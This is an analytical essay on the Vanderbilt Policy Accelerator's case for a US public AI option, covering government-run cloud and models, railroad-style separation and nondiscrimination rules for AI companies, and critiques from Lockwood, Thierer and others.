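# The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's case for a US public AI option

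## What the proposal is

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (VPA), a policy center at Vanderbilt University directed by the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman, drafts proposals on economic regulation. Since October 2023 it has argued that the US government should own and run some of the infrastructure behind artificial intelligence, and regulate private AI companies roughly as it has regulated railroads and telephone companies. In September 2024, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, by Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, combined the two ideas under the name "public AI". Pascal had spent more than a decade as a policymaker in the US government, including seven years at the White House.

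The proposal is a response to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On July 25, 2024, Altman wrote in the Washington Post that the world faced a choice between a future in which the United States and its allies lead in AI and spread its benefits, and one in which authoritarian governments use AI to keep and extend their power (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). He wrote that there was "no third option". He called for tighter security, many more data centers and power plants, a policy on AI exports and foreign investment, and international models for setting norms.

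Sitaraman and Pascal read this as implying that companies like OpenAI are the democracies' defense against Chinese dominance. They connect that claim with a wider argument, common in national security debates, that any restraint on the leading American companies lets China win the AI race. The link to Altman is their interpretation, and his list does give government plenty to do. Sitaraman and Pascal agree that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI, but they deny that the way to do it is to depend on a few dominant companies whose market power nobody regulates.

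### The AI tech stack

Both parts of the proposal refer to the "tech stack", the supply chain that ends in a product such as ChatGPT. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2023 policy brief by Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates the stack by tracing a question typed into ChatGPT. ChatGPT is an application, the top layer and the one most people see. It passes the question to a model, which in 2023 was GPT-4, a large program that has learned statistical patterns from enormous quantities of data. The model runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which rents out computing power from Microsoft's data centers. Those data centers depend on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. Making the most advanced chips requires machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells,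 at $150 million to $200 million each.

From the bottom up, the layers are hardware, cloud infrastructure, data and models, and applications. Several of VPA's rules apply to the data and models layer, which *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides into the data, the foundation models that developers train on the data, and the means of access to those models. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other companies can build many applications. Some developers let anyone download their models, while others keep them on their own servers and let outside software send requests through an interface, known as an API. A start-up that builds its product on someone else's API depends on the model's owner, which may sell a competing product.

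### What government would own and run

A public option is a good or service that government provides at a set price, alongside private versions that people can still choose. Sitaraman developed the idea with the law professor Anne Alstott in a 2019 book, *The Public Option*. One of the book's examples is the public library, which lends books while private bookshops continue to sell them. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Project on Public Options and Governance* gives the example of the Postal Service, which competes with FedEx and UPS to deliver parcels. The parcel service is the closer parallel to AI. A private carrier that raises its prices risks losing customers to the post office, and competition from private carriers gives the post office a reason to maintain the quality of its service.

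For AI, Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to build more data centers, and to train and host models on cloud infrastructure that it owns and operates. They also want it to organize public data so that developers can train models on it for national security and other public purposes. They consider it critical that the government hire many more AI specialists. They complain that federal agencies have for years contracted out their technical work, at high prices and with some conspicuous failures, such as the 2013 launch of the federal health insurance website. Staff who can build AI systems can also judge whether a contractor's system is any good.

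Sitaraman and Pascal set a strict standard for public ownership. They do not count the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal program that gives researchers access to computing power, as truly public, because it relies on the dominant companies for much of what it provides.

The proposals all include a public cloud, but they differ on whether the government should also train its own models. In the 2023 brief, Sitaraman and Narechania proposed a public cloud and public stores of data that outside developers would use to build their own models. The 2024 paper added models trained by the government. In a later essay, *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled the American industry with a cheap and capable model, Sitaraman called for a public option only in cloud infrastructure.

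The government would not make chips under any of these versions. For hardware, Narechania and Sitaraman look to industrial policy, chiefly the $52.7 billion that Congress committed to semiconductors in 2022, and ask officials to consider competition when they choose whom to fund. A public cloud would reduce the government's dependence on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but it would still have to buy chips from Nvidia or one of its few rivals.

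A public option adds a public provider alongside private companies, which remain privately owned. It differs from a government shareholding, in which the state owns part of a private company that private managers still run, and from nationalization, in which the state takes over the company.

### The rules for private companies

Sitaraman and Pascal would pair the public option with public-utility-style regulation. Under antitrust law, the government usually sues companies one at a time, after they have done harm. Utility regulation instead sets rules for a whole industry in advance. Narechania and Sitaraman use "antimonopoly" for the full set of tools against monopoly and oligopoly, including antitrust.

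Structural separation forbids the owner of essential infrastructure to own businesses that depend on it. The precedent that Narechania and Sitaraman cite is the Hepburn Act of 1906, in which Congress barred railroads from carrying commodities produced by companies in which they held a stake. A railroad with its own coal mine could otherwise refuse to carry a rival's coal, or charge a ruinous price for it. In AI, Sitaraman and Pascal suggest separations between chip makers, cloud providers and model developers. Under a full version of the rule:

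- Nvidia could design chips, but could not run a cloud service or own a model developer.
- Google, which sells cloud computing and trains its own models, would have to split the two businesses. Microsoft would presumably have to give up its financial stake in OpenAI.
- OpenAI could not set itself up as a cloud provider. It could probably keep ChatGPT, since Sitaraman and Pascal name no separation between models and applications.

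The separation between cloud and models matters most to VPA. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that regulators might find it useful for one company to both make chips and run a cloud, in which case the first separation would be between cloud and models.

A nondiscrimination rule is milder. It lets a company own businesses at several layers but requires it to serve every customer, including its own subsidiaries, on equal terms. Nvidia and TSMC could not favor some buyers over others, at least while chips are scarce. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have to offer their cloud services to everyone at uniform, published prices, so Microsoft could not sell computing power to OpenAI on better terms than to OpenAI's competitors. A model developer would have to give outside application makers the same access to its model as its own products get. The rule has to cover price as well as access, because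 a company could otherwise set a price its rivals cannot afford.

Narechania and Sitaraman think nondiscrimination rules are harder to enforce than separation. A regulator who suspects unequal treatment has to audit prices and practices, or wait for complaints from businesses that may be afraid to report the platform they depend on. To enforce separation, the regulator only has to check which businesses the company is in. They still see a use for both rules, since a cloud provider with no model business of its own could favor some of the developers it serves over others.

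Sitaraman and Pascal are much vaguer about foreign ownership. In other infrastructure industries, US law has required directors to be American citizens and owners to be mostly American. They would apply similar rules across the AI stack, depending on the national security stakes at each layer, but they do not rank the layers. A rule for cloud providers or model developers could easily cap the share that foreign investors may hold and require American directors. Ownership rules are harder to apply to chips. Nvidia is American, but TSMC and ASML are not, and a strict rule at that layer would shut out suppliers that Nvidia needs. Sitaraman and Pascal also group export controls with these rules, though export controls could restrict a chip maker's sales abroad without affecting who owns it.

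The 2023 brief instead included interoperability rules, which make it easier to switch providers, as when a telephone customer keeps the same number with a new company. It also discussed licensing. VPA has since covered regulation in more detail. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (September 2025) covers separation, neutrality and interoperability for cloud providers, and *AI Neutrality* (January 2026) would apply a rule like net neutrality to foundation models. Both are listed in VPA's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, along with a paper on competition in federal AI purchasing (February 2024) and *The Global Rise of Public AI* (May 2025), a study of government programs in nine countries. In that last paper, "public AI" means only what governments provide, not regulation.

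### How VPA would get it built

Other VPA papers deal with finding people, chips and buildings. Sitaraman and Eyre (2023) cover staffing in *Building Public Capacity on Artificial Intelligence*, which proposes two new bodies. The president would create one of them, a US Artificial Intelligence Service, by executive order. It would be modeled on the US Digital Service, which the Obama administration founded in 2014 to repair and improve government websites. The new service would send AI specialists to federal agencies to help them build tools and to explain the technology to regulators who have to apply existing law to it. A fast-track hiring authority would allow two-year appointments, extendable to four, so that engineers could come from private companies without becoming career civil servants. Initial funding could come from an existing technology account in the White House budget office,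 which funded the Digital Service with $8 million in fiscal year 2021.

Congress would create a US Technology Administration, led by a Senate-confirmed administrator, and move the government's scattered technology offices into it, including the new AI service. Neither the Administration nor the AI service would operate a cloud. Sitaraman and Eyre intend the AI service only for civilian agencies, which leaves open who would staff the military and intelligence work that is central to the 2024 paper.

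In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (2024), Joel Dodge, VPA's director of industrial policy and economic security, argues that a president could start a public cloud without waiting for Congress to fund one. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president buy goods essential to national defense, and Dodge argues that advanced AI chips qualify. Purchases above $50 million normally need congressional approval, but the president can waive that requirement by finding that a shortage would severely impair national defense. Dodge says presidents often waive such limits. Another part of the Act would let the government put its orders ahead of those of private buyers, though Dodge admits that this could displace important private uses while chips are scarce.

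The plan's weak point is its funding. The Act caps its fund at $750 million, excluding the current year's appropriation. Dodge puts the price of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, at up to $30,000. At that price, $750 million would buy 25,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings, power or staff. Dodge cites an estimate that Microsoft needed 160,000 chips (20,000 eight-chip units) to put ChatGPT into its search engine. The plan would therefore pay for what Dodge calls a pilot. Dodge also asks Congress to raise the limits, and suggests that an executive order could assign the pilot to one of several departments or build it out of NAIRR.

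Asad Ramzanali, VPA's director of AI and technology policy, would have the government buy data centers after prices fall. His *After the AI Crash* (March 2026) describes what Congress might do if investors lose faith in AI and the building boom collapses. Some data center owners would go bankrupt, particularly smaller cloud companies and the special-purpose companies that finance construction. Their buildings, including the chips and sometimes an attached power plant, could come up for sale at a steep discount. Congress could authorize the national laboratories, which already run much of the public computing behind NAIRR, to buy them and turn them into a public cloud. State computing projects could also bid. Ramzanali warns government bidders against driving up the price of assets that nobody else wants.

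This is the cheapest way to acquire a large public cloud, but also the least dependable, because it depends on a crash. The government would also be buying used chips, and Ramzanali notes in the same paper that financial experts question the schedules companies use to depreciate their chips. Separately, Ramzanali treats any public stake in companies that receive relief in a crash as a condition of that relief.

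### What the proposal leaves open

None of these plans covers the training of a government foundation model, and Sitaraman and Pascal give no total cost for public AI, although they expect critics to call it too expensive. They question whether the $455 million that the White House had requested for an AI program at the Department of Energy would be enough for that program's aims, but they do not say how much would be.

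Sitaraman and Pascal also set no target for the number of chips or data centers, or for how capable the government's models should be. Those choices could change the size of the project many times over. A modest model might be enough to improve the administration of veterans' benefits, which they mention as a use that private companies neglect. But they also want public employees and independent researchers to be able to build frontier models, the most advanced of their day, to test them for dangers. That would require keeping close to the private sector's capabilities, and five companies alone expected capital spending of about $700 billion in 2026, by Ramzanali's figures.

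The proposal deliberately sets aside the dispute over whether developers should publish their models for anyone to download (open models) or keep them on their own servers (closed models). A government that trains models will find this question hard to avoid. If it publishes a model, both American start-ups and the Chinese military can use it for free.

It is also unsettled who the customers would be. In 2023 Sitaraman and Narechania envisioned a cloud for researchers, start-ups and other developers who did not want to depend on the three big providers. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the public option would increase competition even if it were "limited to public uses, and not commercially available", because the government could then do work in-house when contractors' offers were poor. Dodge would start with government users and let others in later. A cloud that only agencies may use hardly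 fits the 2019 definition of a public option, since nobody outside government can choose it. It might still improve the government's bargaining position with contractors, but a start-up that cannot afford Microsoft's prices would find it no easier to rent computing power.

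## The argument from monopoly and national security

VPA's case begins with concentration in the AI industry. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that a few companies control the chips and cloud services AI depends on, that a few will probably control the best models too, and that the market will not correct this by itself. Sitaraman and Pascal add that relying on such companies makes a government less secure.

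### Why a few companies dominate

As chips have become harder to make, fewer companies have been able to make them. According to estimates that Narechania and Sitaraman collected in 2023, Nvidia had 80 to 95 percent of the market for the graphics chips that train AI models. TSMC had 58.5 percent of the contract manufacturing market in 2022, and Samsung was the only other company that could make chips as small and powerful.

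Cloud businesses are expensive to build and hard for customers to leave. Customers who switch may have to rewrite software, hire people who know the new system, and pay an "egress fee" to take their data out. Some businesses said they would not switch even for a 20 percent discount. Developers also write software for the cloud with the most users, and that software attracts more users. Amazon had 30 to 40 percent of the market, Microsoft about 20 percent, and Google less.

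Models are also expensive to build. Meta used about $25 million worth of Nvidia chips to train one of its early models, and websites such as Reddit have begun to charge for text that developers used to take for free. Narechania and Sitaraman also describe a feedback loop in which the developer of the first model on the market collects data from users and uses it to improve the model, which attracts more users. They conclude that in many fields only one or a few foundation models are likely to emerge for each type of application. This conclusion is a forecast, unlike their figures for chips and clouds, which described an existing market. The feedback loop also works only if developers keep training a model on what its users do with it.

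The largest companies operate at several layers. Google is active at all four, and Microsoft at most of them if its investment in OpenAI counts. A newcomer to one layer may therefore have to compete at all of them to survive.

### What they could do with that power

High prices are the simplest harm. Narechania and Sitaraman put Amazon's margin on cloud services at around 30 percent. They cite an estimate by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, that fifty large software companies could add about $100 billion to their market value by running their own data centers. Most stay with their providers anyway, which economists call lock-in.

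A dominant supplier can also choose whom to serve. TSMC put Apple ahead of other customers during a chip shortage, and one industry website reported that Nvidia preferred not to give large allocations to companies trying to compete with it. Microsoft threatened to cut off search engines that licensed its search data if they used the data to train their own AI.

Several companies have complained that Amazon copied products they ran on its cloud. In 2019, for example, Amazon released a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source database. A dominant company can also buy a promising start-up before it becomes a rival. Venture capitalists avoid investing in markets where they expect copying or early acquisition, which they call a "kill zone".

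Much of this evidence comes from phones, databases and search. Narechania and Sitaraman admit that AI came into wide use too recently to have much of a record, and that ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines, has not obviously abused its position. They predict that AI companies will behave as other technology companies have.

Suppose a start-up sells an AI writing assistant and rents its computing from Microsoft, which sells a competing assistant with Office. The start-up pays $1 million a month. If Microsoft's margin is 30 percent, like Amazon's, the computing costs Microsoft $700,000. Microsoft can run its own assistant at that cost, which gives it a $300,000 monthly advantage even if it treats the start-up fairly. Microsoft could also raise the price, serve OpenAI first when chips are scarce, or add the start-up's popular features to Office. The start-up could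 move to Amazon or Google, but moving is expensive and both also sell AI products. An investor who foresees these problems may never fund the company.

### Why they want rules in advance

The start-up could sue, but Narechania and Sitaraman think the Supreme Court has made such cases hard to win:

- In 2009 the Court rejected a complaint from internet providers that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own retail service cheaply. Since AT&T had no duty to sell to them at wholesale, it had no duty to offer them fair terms.
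- A company that accuses a rival of selling below cost to drive it out of business must show that the rival could later recover its losses.
- Under the "essential facilities" doctrine, a monopolist must share something that its competitors need and cannot feasibly build. In 2004 the Court declined either to adopt the doctrine or to reject it.

Congress could fix these problems by rewriting antitrust law. The stronger arguments for setting rules in advance are practical. A lawsuit can take years, and the competitor may be gone before it ends. Judges rarely have technical expertise. A start-up that runs on Microsoft's cloud has good reason not to sue Microsoft.

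Narechania and Sitaraman reject the advice to wait to regulate AI until the technology settles down. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators know too little to act early on, and by the time they know enough, the industry is too powerful to regulate. They think regulators already know enough about AI, because the industry's basic structure is stable even though its products change quickly. They also deny that regulation must slow innovation. They argue that rules preventing internet carriers from favoring their own applications helped other companies' applications flourish.

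The claim of stability is doubtful, because Narechania and Sitaraman themselves describe Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft designing chips to reduce their reliance on Nvidia, while Nvidia moves into cloud computing. They sensibly leave open whether the law should separate chips from cloud computing, and they acknowledge that a badly designed rule could keep newcomers out. There is still a good case for regulating the cloud, where the conflict of interest is plain, but a weaker one for setting rules across the whole stack at once.

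### Why open models are only a partial remedy

Narechania and Sitaraman give four reasons why good models that anyone can download for free would not be enough, even though the developer of such a model has little power over the start-ups that use it.

"Open" covers many degrees of access. Meta's license for Llama 3.1, for example, requires the company's approval for applications with more than 700 million users. Open models also don't reduce concentration in chips and clouds. A developer who downloads one still has to run it, probably on a cloud whose owner sells a competing model and can build that model into its other products. A company can also use openness to dominate a market. Google gave away the Android operating system, developers wrote applications for it, and phone users ended up with two real choices, Android and Apple.

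They also mention Linux, the free operating system, which has only about 4 percent of the desktop market. It is a poor example for their purpose because it runs much of the cloud. The point about the lower layers still holds, but it supports a public cloud more than a public model. If good open models exist, the main thing a start-up lacks is an independent place to run them.

### What a public option would add

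A nondiscrimination rule would help the start-up with the writing assistant less than it might seem. Microsoft would have to charge its own assistant the same $1 million a month, but it would be paying itself. Separation would remove this conflict of interest, and a public cloud would give the start-up an alternative to Microsoft.

That alternative would discipline Microsoft's prices, as the post office does with parcels. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that private competition also disciplines public services, citing a 1977 study which found that the city of Minneapolis collected waste more efficiently once private collectors competed with it. But the study does not show that a public service can bring down an oligopoly's prices, which is what VPA needs to show.

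A public cloud can take customers from Microsoft only until it is full, and a pilot of 25,000 chips would fill quickly. Narechania and Sitaraman themselves expect a public cloud to increase competition only "marginally". In the 2023 brief, they offered it as a complement or an alternative to regulation, but at any scale that VPA has costed, it could only be a complement.

### Independence from a few suppliers

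In *New Research Offers Blueprint to Build Public AI* (2024), the Economic Security Project's press release launching the national security paper, Sitaraman warned of dependence on "powerful private actors who might not share America's national interests". Sitaraman and Pascal give four reasons for public AI, the first of which combines independence and innovation.

On innovation, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on the government's role in developing new technologies. It also says that, according to textbook economics, companies with little competition and no regulation will abuse their power and fail to innovate. The textbook argument supports competition or regulation, but it doesn't show whether a government laboratory would do better. Mazzucato's history supports public investment, but much public investment goes to research that the government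 does not run.

Sitaraman and Pascal use Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, as their example of dependence. In 2023 Musk acknowledged withholding the service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. They ask whether one person should be able to choose to undermine American policy in a war. An AI company that disagreed with the government could also withhold its products, and a sole supplier could demand higher prices or other concessions.

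The paper's best example for public ownership is a company refusing to cooperate with a military operation. A contract or a legal duty to serve might oblige the company to cooperate, but enforcing either could take longer than the operation allows. A second supplier would help unless its owner objected too. If the government had its own system, it would not need a company's consent.

The CrowdStrike example is much weaker. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed Windows computers around the world and disrupted airlines. Sitaraman and Pascal treat the outage as a warning about sole suppliers. In a critique of the paper, Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, points out that CrowdStrike was not a sole supplier, since some airlines were unaffected because they had chosen other software. He adds that CrowdStrike had such deep access to Windows because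 Microsoft had opened the system to companies competing with its own security products. The outage therefore supports using several suppliers, and a government-built program installed on every federal computer would carry the same risk.

Sitaraman and Pascal cite the CrowdStrike outage, a hack of Microsoft's government customers, and a whistleblower who said Microsoft had chosen profit over security. Strict security standards could address that problem without public ownership. When Ramzanali examined national security risks in cloud computing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in 2025, the reforms listed in the Accelerator's summary were all regulations, including designating cloud services as critical infrastructure.

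### Work that private companies neglect

The second reason is that companies underinvest in work that benefits the public but earns little. Sitaraman and Pascal contrast the billions spent on choosing which videos and advertisements people see with the small effort devoted to veterans' benefits. They want public AI to let researchers work on problems such as hunger and disease without having to earn a return.

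The national security argument shows that the government should pay for AI work, but the government could still hire companies to do it, as it does when it buys fighter jets. Sitaraman and Pascal anticipate this objection and reply that defense projects run late and over budget, some products do not work, and the Pentagon keeps hiring the same companies because it has few alternatives and has already spent so much with them. If the government could build AI itself, contractors would have to offer better terms to win the work.

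The comparison fits some AI better than others. Software built for one intelligence agency resembles a weapons system because it has a single buyer and a supplier that is hard to replace. Ordinary cloud computing has many buyers, so an agency can at least compare its price with what others pay. The government's threat to build in-house is credible only if it already has the staff and computers.

Sitaraman and Pascal add that with its own cloud, the government would not have to pay for shareholders' profits. At a margin of 30 percent, a provider that charges $100 for computing spends $70 to supply it. A government cloud could therefore cost up to 43 percent more to run than the provider's before buying from the provider became cheaper. That is a generous allowance, but Sitaraman and Pascal do not estimate what a government cloud would cost to run.

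They also say that contracting is slower than developing a solution in-house. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, instead consider speed the main benefit of outsourcing, because a government that buys from companies need not wait years to build its own system. Both could be right at different stages. An agency that already has engineers and a data center may well meet a new need faster than one that has to run a tender, but it first has to hire the engineers and build the data center. Sitaraman and Parek still oppose heavy outsourcing because it can entrench the dominant companies and leave officials with too little knowledge to act independently of their contractors.

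### Safety and accountability

The third reason is that AI should be safe, protect people's rights and strengthen democracy, and technology companies have a poor record on all three. Sitaraman and Pascal list failures to protect children and privacy, among others, and note that global companies also comply with the demands of authoritarian governments. They think an American alternative that respected rights would appeal to countries choosing between American and Chinese technology.

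The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator concedes that the US government has committed abuses of its own, including the surveillance of civil rights leaders and the bulk collection of data. It therefore proposes strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI. It argues that public ownership adds democratic accountability, since Congress, the courts and the press can scrutinize a public program more easily than a private company.

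That is plausible for a model that helps veterans claim benefits. It is much less plausible for a classified military system, which the press cannot see and most members of Congress know little about. A safe public model would also not protect people who keep using private ones, and regulating private AI would address any danger from it more directly.

### Who should meet a superintelligence first

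The last reason concerns catastrophic risks, which Sitaraman and Pascal call remote but not negligible. Companies spend too little on safety research, they argue, because its benefits go to everyone, which is why they want the government to have frontier models to test. They also argue that if a "superintelligence", a system far more capable than people, ever appears, public employees should be the first to deal with it:

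- Officials would probably encounter it in a closed, classified facility, where they could contain it more easily than a company could in an ordinary office.
- Companies have a commercial incentive to release a system before they have tested it enough.
- The government has decades of experience in guarding nuclear weapons, disease samples and state secrets.

These are reasonable grounds for wanting officials to encounter the system first, but a public option would not make that happen. Private laboratories would keep working alongside it, and whoever was ahead would encounter the system first. For that to be officials, the government would have to overtake every private laboratory, or Congress would have to move the most dangerous research into government facilities. Moving the research would come close to nationalizing frontier AI, which Sitaraman and Pascal do not propose.

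Regulation could achieve part of the same aim. Congress could require companies to do their riskiest work under government security and to let officials test a system before its release. Sitaraman and Pascal observe that the government either runs dangerous activities itself or regulates them heavily. Private companies, for example, operate nuclear power plants under federal license. The point about commercial incentives is also weaker than they suggest, because a government that builds AI to stay ahead of China also has reasons to hurry.

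### Would a public cloud end the dependence?

A public option would end some of the government's dependence on private companies. An agency that rents computing from Microsoft relies on Microsoft every day, whereas a government with its own data centers could keep using the chips it had already bought after a dispute with Nvidia. The dispute would affect it only as it needed repairs, software updates and replacements. Nvidia is also an American company, so the government could try to use the Defense Production Act to put its orders first.

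The government would still need new chips for a public cloud, and the chip market is even more concentrated than the cloud market. Many of the alternatives to Nvidia's chips that Narechania and Sitaraman describe are designed by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the companies that a public cloud is meant to avoid. Lockwood notes that chip designers all rely on TSMC's factories, so a war over Taiwan would cut off the supply to public and private clouds alike. More factories outside Taiwan would reduce that danger.

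If the government owned the cloud, it would also need a model to run on it. It could download an open model at little cost and use it without anyone's permission. But if the best models were closed, the government would have to train its own or keep dealing with a private developer, which could still refuse to supply it.

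## The objections and the replies

Of the critics discussed here, only Glenn Lockwood examined the paper itself, in *A critique of the call for public AI* (October 2024). The others made arguments that count against public AI while writing about other subjects. Eric Schmidt, James Lewis and Robert Atkinson, whom Sitaraman and Pascal try to answer, defended large technology companies before the paper appeared. The free-market critics of 2026 attacked government control of AI companies in general.

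### National champions and China

Schmidt, who used to run Google and co-chaired a federal commission on AI and national security, prefers the industry to regulate itself. Sitaraman and Pascal quote his remark that China is "not busy stopping things because of regulation". Lewis, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2022 that there was no evidence that monopolies were holding back American innovation. He thought the middle of a conflict with China was a bad time to experiment with breaking up large companies. Atkinson, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued in 2024 that America needs its technology giants to beat China's. Bell Labs is a favorite example of this camp, and Sitaraman and Pascal cite Atkinson for it. The AT&T research division invented the transistor while AT&T had a near-monopoly on American telephone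 service.

Sitaraman and Pascal reply that AT&T was a regulated monopoly. The government controlled its rates and required it to serve the public, and the regulated profits paid for Bell Labs. Bell Labs therefore doesn't show that companies innovate best when nobody restrains them. But AT&T also made its own telephone equipment and ran the network that used it, the kind of combination VPA's separation rule would forbid. It could afford Bell Labs partly because it had so few competitors. Bell Labs is therefore a good precedent for regulating prices and service, but not for separation. Sitaraman and Pascal admit in a footnote that others, including the law professor Tim Wu, think competition would have produced more innovation than a regulated monopoly did.

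Their other reply is that American companies do not always act in the national interest. Most big technology companies operate in China, depend on Chinese factories, or have tried to enter the Chinese market. Members of Congress have asked for an investigation of Microsoft's $1.5 billion deal with an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Lockwood shares some of this concern, though he expects companies to distance themselves from China as relations worsen. Foreign ties are a good reason not to take a company's patriotism for granted. But small companies can have these ties as easily as dominant ones, so they are a stronger argument for export controls and ownership rules than for breaking up the stack.

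### How much competition there is in 2026

Lockwood asked how Sitaraman and Pascal could see "little competition" in one of the fiercest technology races in history. The amount of competition depends on the layer of the AI stack.

On chips, he objected that AMD also sells processors that train AI models. AMD has since won a multibillion-dollar order from OpenAI, and Broadcom is helping OpenAI develop its own chips, according to *AI and the American Dream*, Sarah Myers West's 2026 testimony to a Senate committee. But according to Ramzanali, Nvidia has invested in every major model developer that a technology giant does not own, in most of the smaller cloud companies, and in Intel, a rival chip maker. The evidence on chips favors VPA, because Nvidia finances some of the demand for its own chips and owns part of the companies most likely to look for alternatives.

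The evidence mostly favors VPA on the cloud too. Ramzanali writes in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two-thirds of the market. The largest customers can shop around. Myers West lists OpenAI's commitments of $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft, $38 billion to Amazon and $22 billion to CoreWeave, one of the smaller cloud companies. But a start-up that spends $1 million a month has much less bargaining power, and the smaller providers may not last. CoreWeave had $14 billion of debt and about $5 billion of revenue in 2025.

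The critics have a better case on models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google collect 88 percent of the revenue from selling access to models, according to figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, cited in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*. But Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point out that the best models perform so similarly that prices stay low. Open and Chinese competitors are only a few months behind, and they give away the kind of model that the leaders sell. The three companies may therefore have little power to raise prices, even though they take most of the revenue.

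Model developers still have the conflict of interest that Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) describe in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. They also build and buy applications that compete with those of the start-ups that pay them for access. A mistreated start-up can switch to a free model, but that may not help if its product needs the best one.

China's progress doesn't settle the argument about champions. Adam Thierer (2025), a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, told Congress that he was stunned by how fast China had caught up. American companies faced none of VPA's rules during that time, so leaving them alone did not preserve a large lead. But if the lead is only a few months, a rule that delayed American developers even briefly could end it, as Lewis fears. VPA could reduce that risk by starting with equal treatment for cloud customers,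 which would leave the leading laboratories intact, whereas full separation would split Google in two.

### The free-market case

Thierer set out the wider case against government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* in June 2026. He distinguishes "hard" nationalization, in which government owns AI companies, from "soft" nationalization, in which it takes shares in them or part of their profits. He opposes both, arguing that officials would pick winners, companies would compete for political favor, and the country would lose the private experimentation that made it a leader in technology. He adds that officials could influence what AI systems tell people. As an example of government interference in a company, he cites U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used the government's special stake to stop the closure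 of an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

Thierer does not discuss a public option, which fits neither of his categories. Most of his objections lose their force if private companies keep operating as before. Someone who distrusted a government chatbot could use ChatGPT, and an entrepreneur who thought the public cloud was badly run could start a better one. His point about patronage still applies. He quotes OECD reports on politicians who interfere in state-owned enterprises and use them to reward friends, and a senator could insist that a public data center go to a particular state. Sitaraman and Pascal propose independent oversight to protect people's rights, but it would also have to cover political interference.

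His criticism of utility regulation is relevant to the other half of VPA's proposal. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who warned in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies already in it. Kahn later joined the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. He decided that the airlines had captured the Board and helped abolish it.

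VPA can reply that separation, its main rule, leaves officials much less to decide than the Civil Aeronautics Board had, since the Board had to rule on individual routes and fares. Nondiscrimination rules require more judgment, and licensing, which the 2023 brief discussed, comes closest to the airline regulation Kahn abolished. Thierer also complains that the Federal Communications Commission's chairman has threatened broadcasters' licenses over their news coverage. A regulator that decided whether OpenAI had treated its customers fairly could similarly pressure the company over ChatGPT's answers. VPA would do well to drop licensing for this reason alone.

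### Lockwood's reply to the paper

Lockwood works in AI infrastructure and used to work in government supercomputing. He considers hiring the biggest obstacle, and he ridicules the paper's hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff". He says that to compete with the leading laboratories, the government would have to pay AI researchers more than it pays the president. It would also have to offer them a clear mission and a workplace that rewards good work, but he found government slow and too tolerant of bad employees when he worked there.

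Sitaraman and Pascal anticipated part of this objection, writing that the need to hire many technical people would be "a feature, not a bug", because the government has outsourced its technical work for too long. That explains why hiring would benefit the government, but not why technical people would take the jobs. The short appointments that Sitaraman and Eyre propose might attract enough engineers to evaluate contractors, and perhaps to run a modest cloud. They would hardly sustain a team that trains frontier models, since its best members could leave at any time for several times the salary.

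Lockwood is also annoyed that the paper takes defense contracting as its model of how government works with industry. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation have provided national supercomputers through contractors for decades. For example, the contractor UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and companies such as IBM build the machines. Lockwood reads the paper as a proposal to absorb all this into the federal government, but it doesn't go that far. It calls the existing AI programs "important steps in the right direction", and its main criticism is that they rely on private companies for computing. VPA has since moved closer to Lockwood's position. Ramzanali would give bankrupt companies' data centers to the national laboratories, which contractors run. That may be the most practical arrangement, but it differs somewhat from the publicly run cloud proposed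 in the 2024 paper.

Lockwood also believes that Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to make its own chips. They invite this mistake by calling for public "AI tech stacks" and listing hardware as one of the layers. But in VPA's plans, including the companion paper by Dodge, the government buys its chips. Lockwood's objection to the cost of copying the whole supply chain is therefore about a larger project than theirs, but his objection to the cost of copying data centers and frontier models still applies.

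He points out that when Congress fails to pass a budget and parts of the government shut down, a data center full of expensive chips could sit idle for weeks. The paper does not address this problem. To make the public system as "resilient" as Sitaraman and Pascal promise, Congress would have to fund it years in advance or exempt it from shutdowns.

#### Railroads and relocation

Lockwood thinks the railroad comparison fails because railroads and coal are each useful to many other industries, while a data center is useless without chips and the chips are useless without a model to run. That difference strengthens the case for separation. A mine could ship some of its coal by barge, but a model developer cannot do without computing, so a cloud owner that also sells models has more power over its rivals than the railroad had. Lockwood also observes that integration can hurt a company, citing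 Intel, which both designs and manufactures chips and has fared worse than Nvidia, which only designs them. But if integration is often a mistake, a ban on it would harm the industry less.

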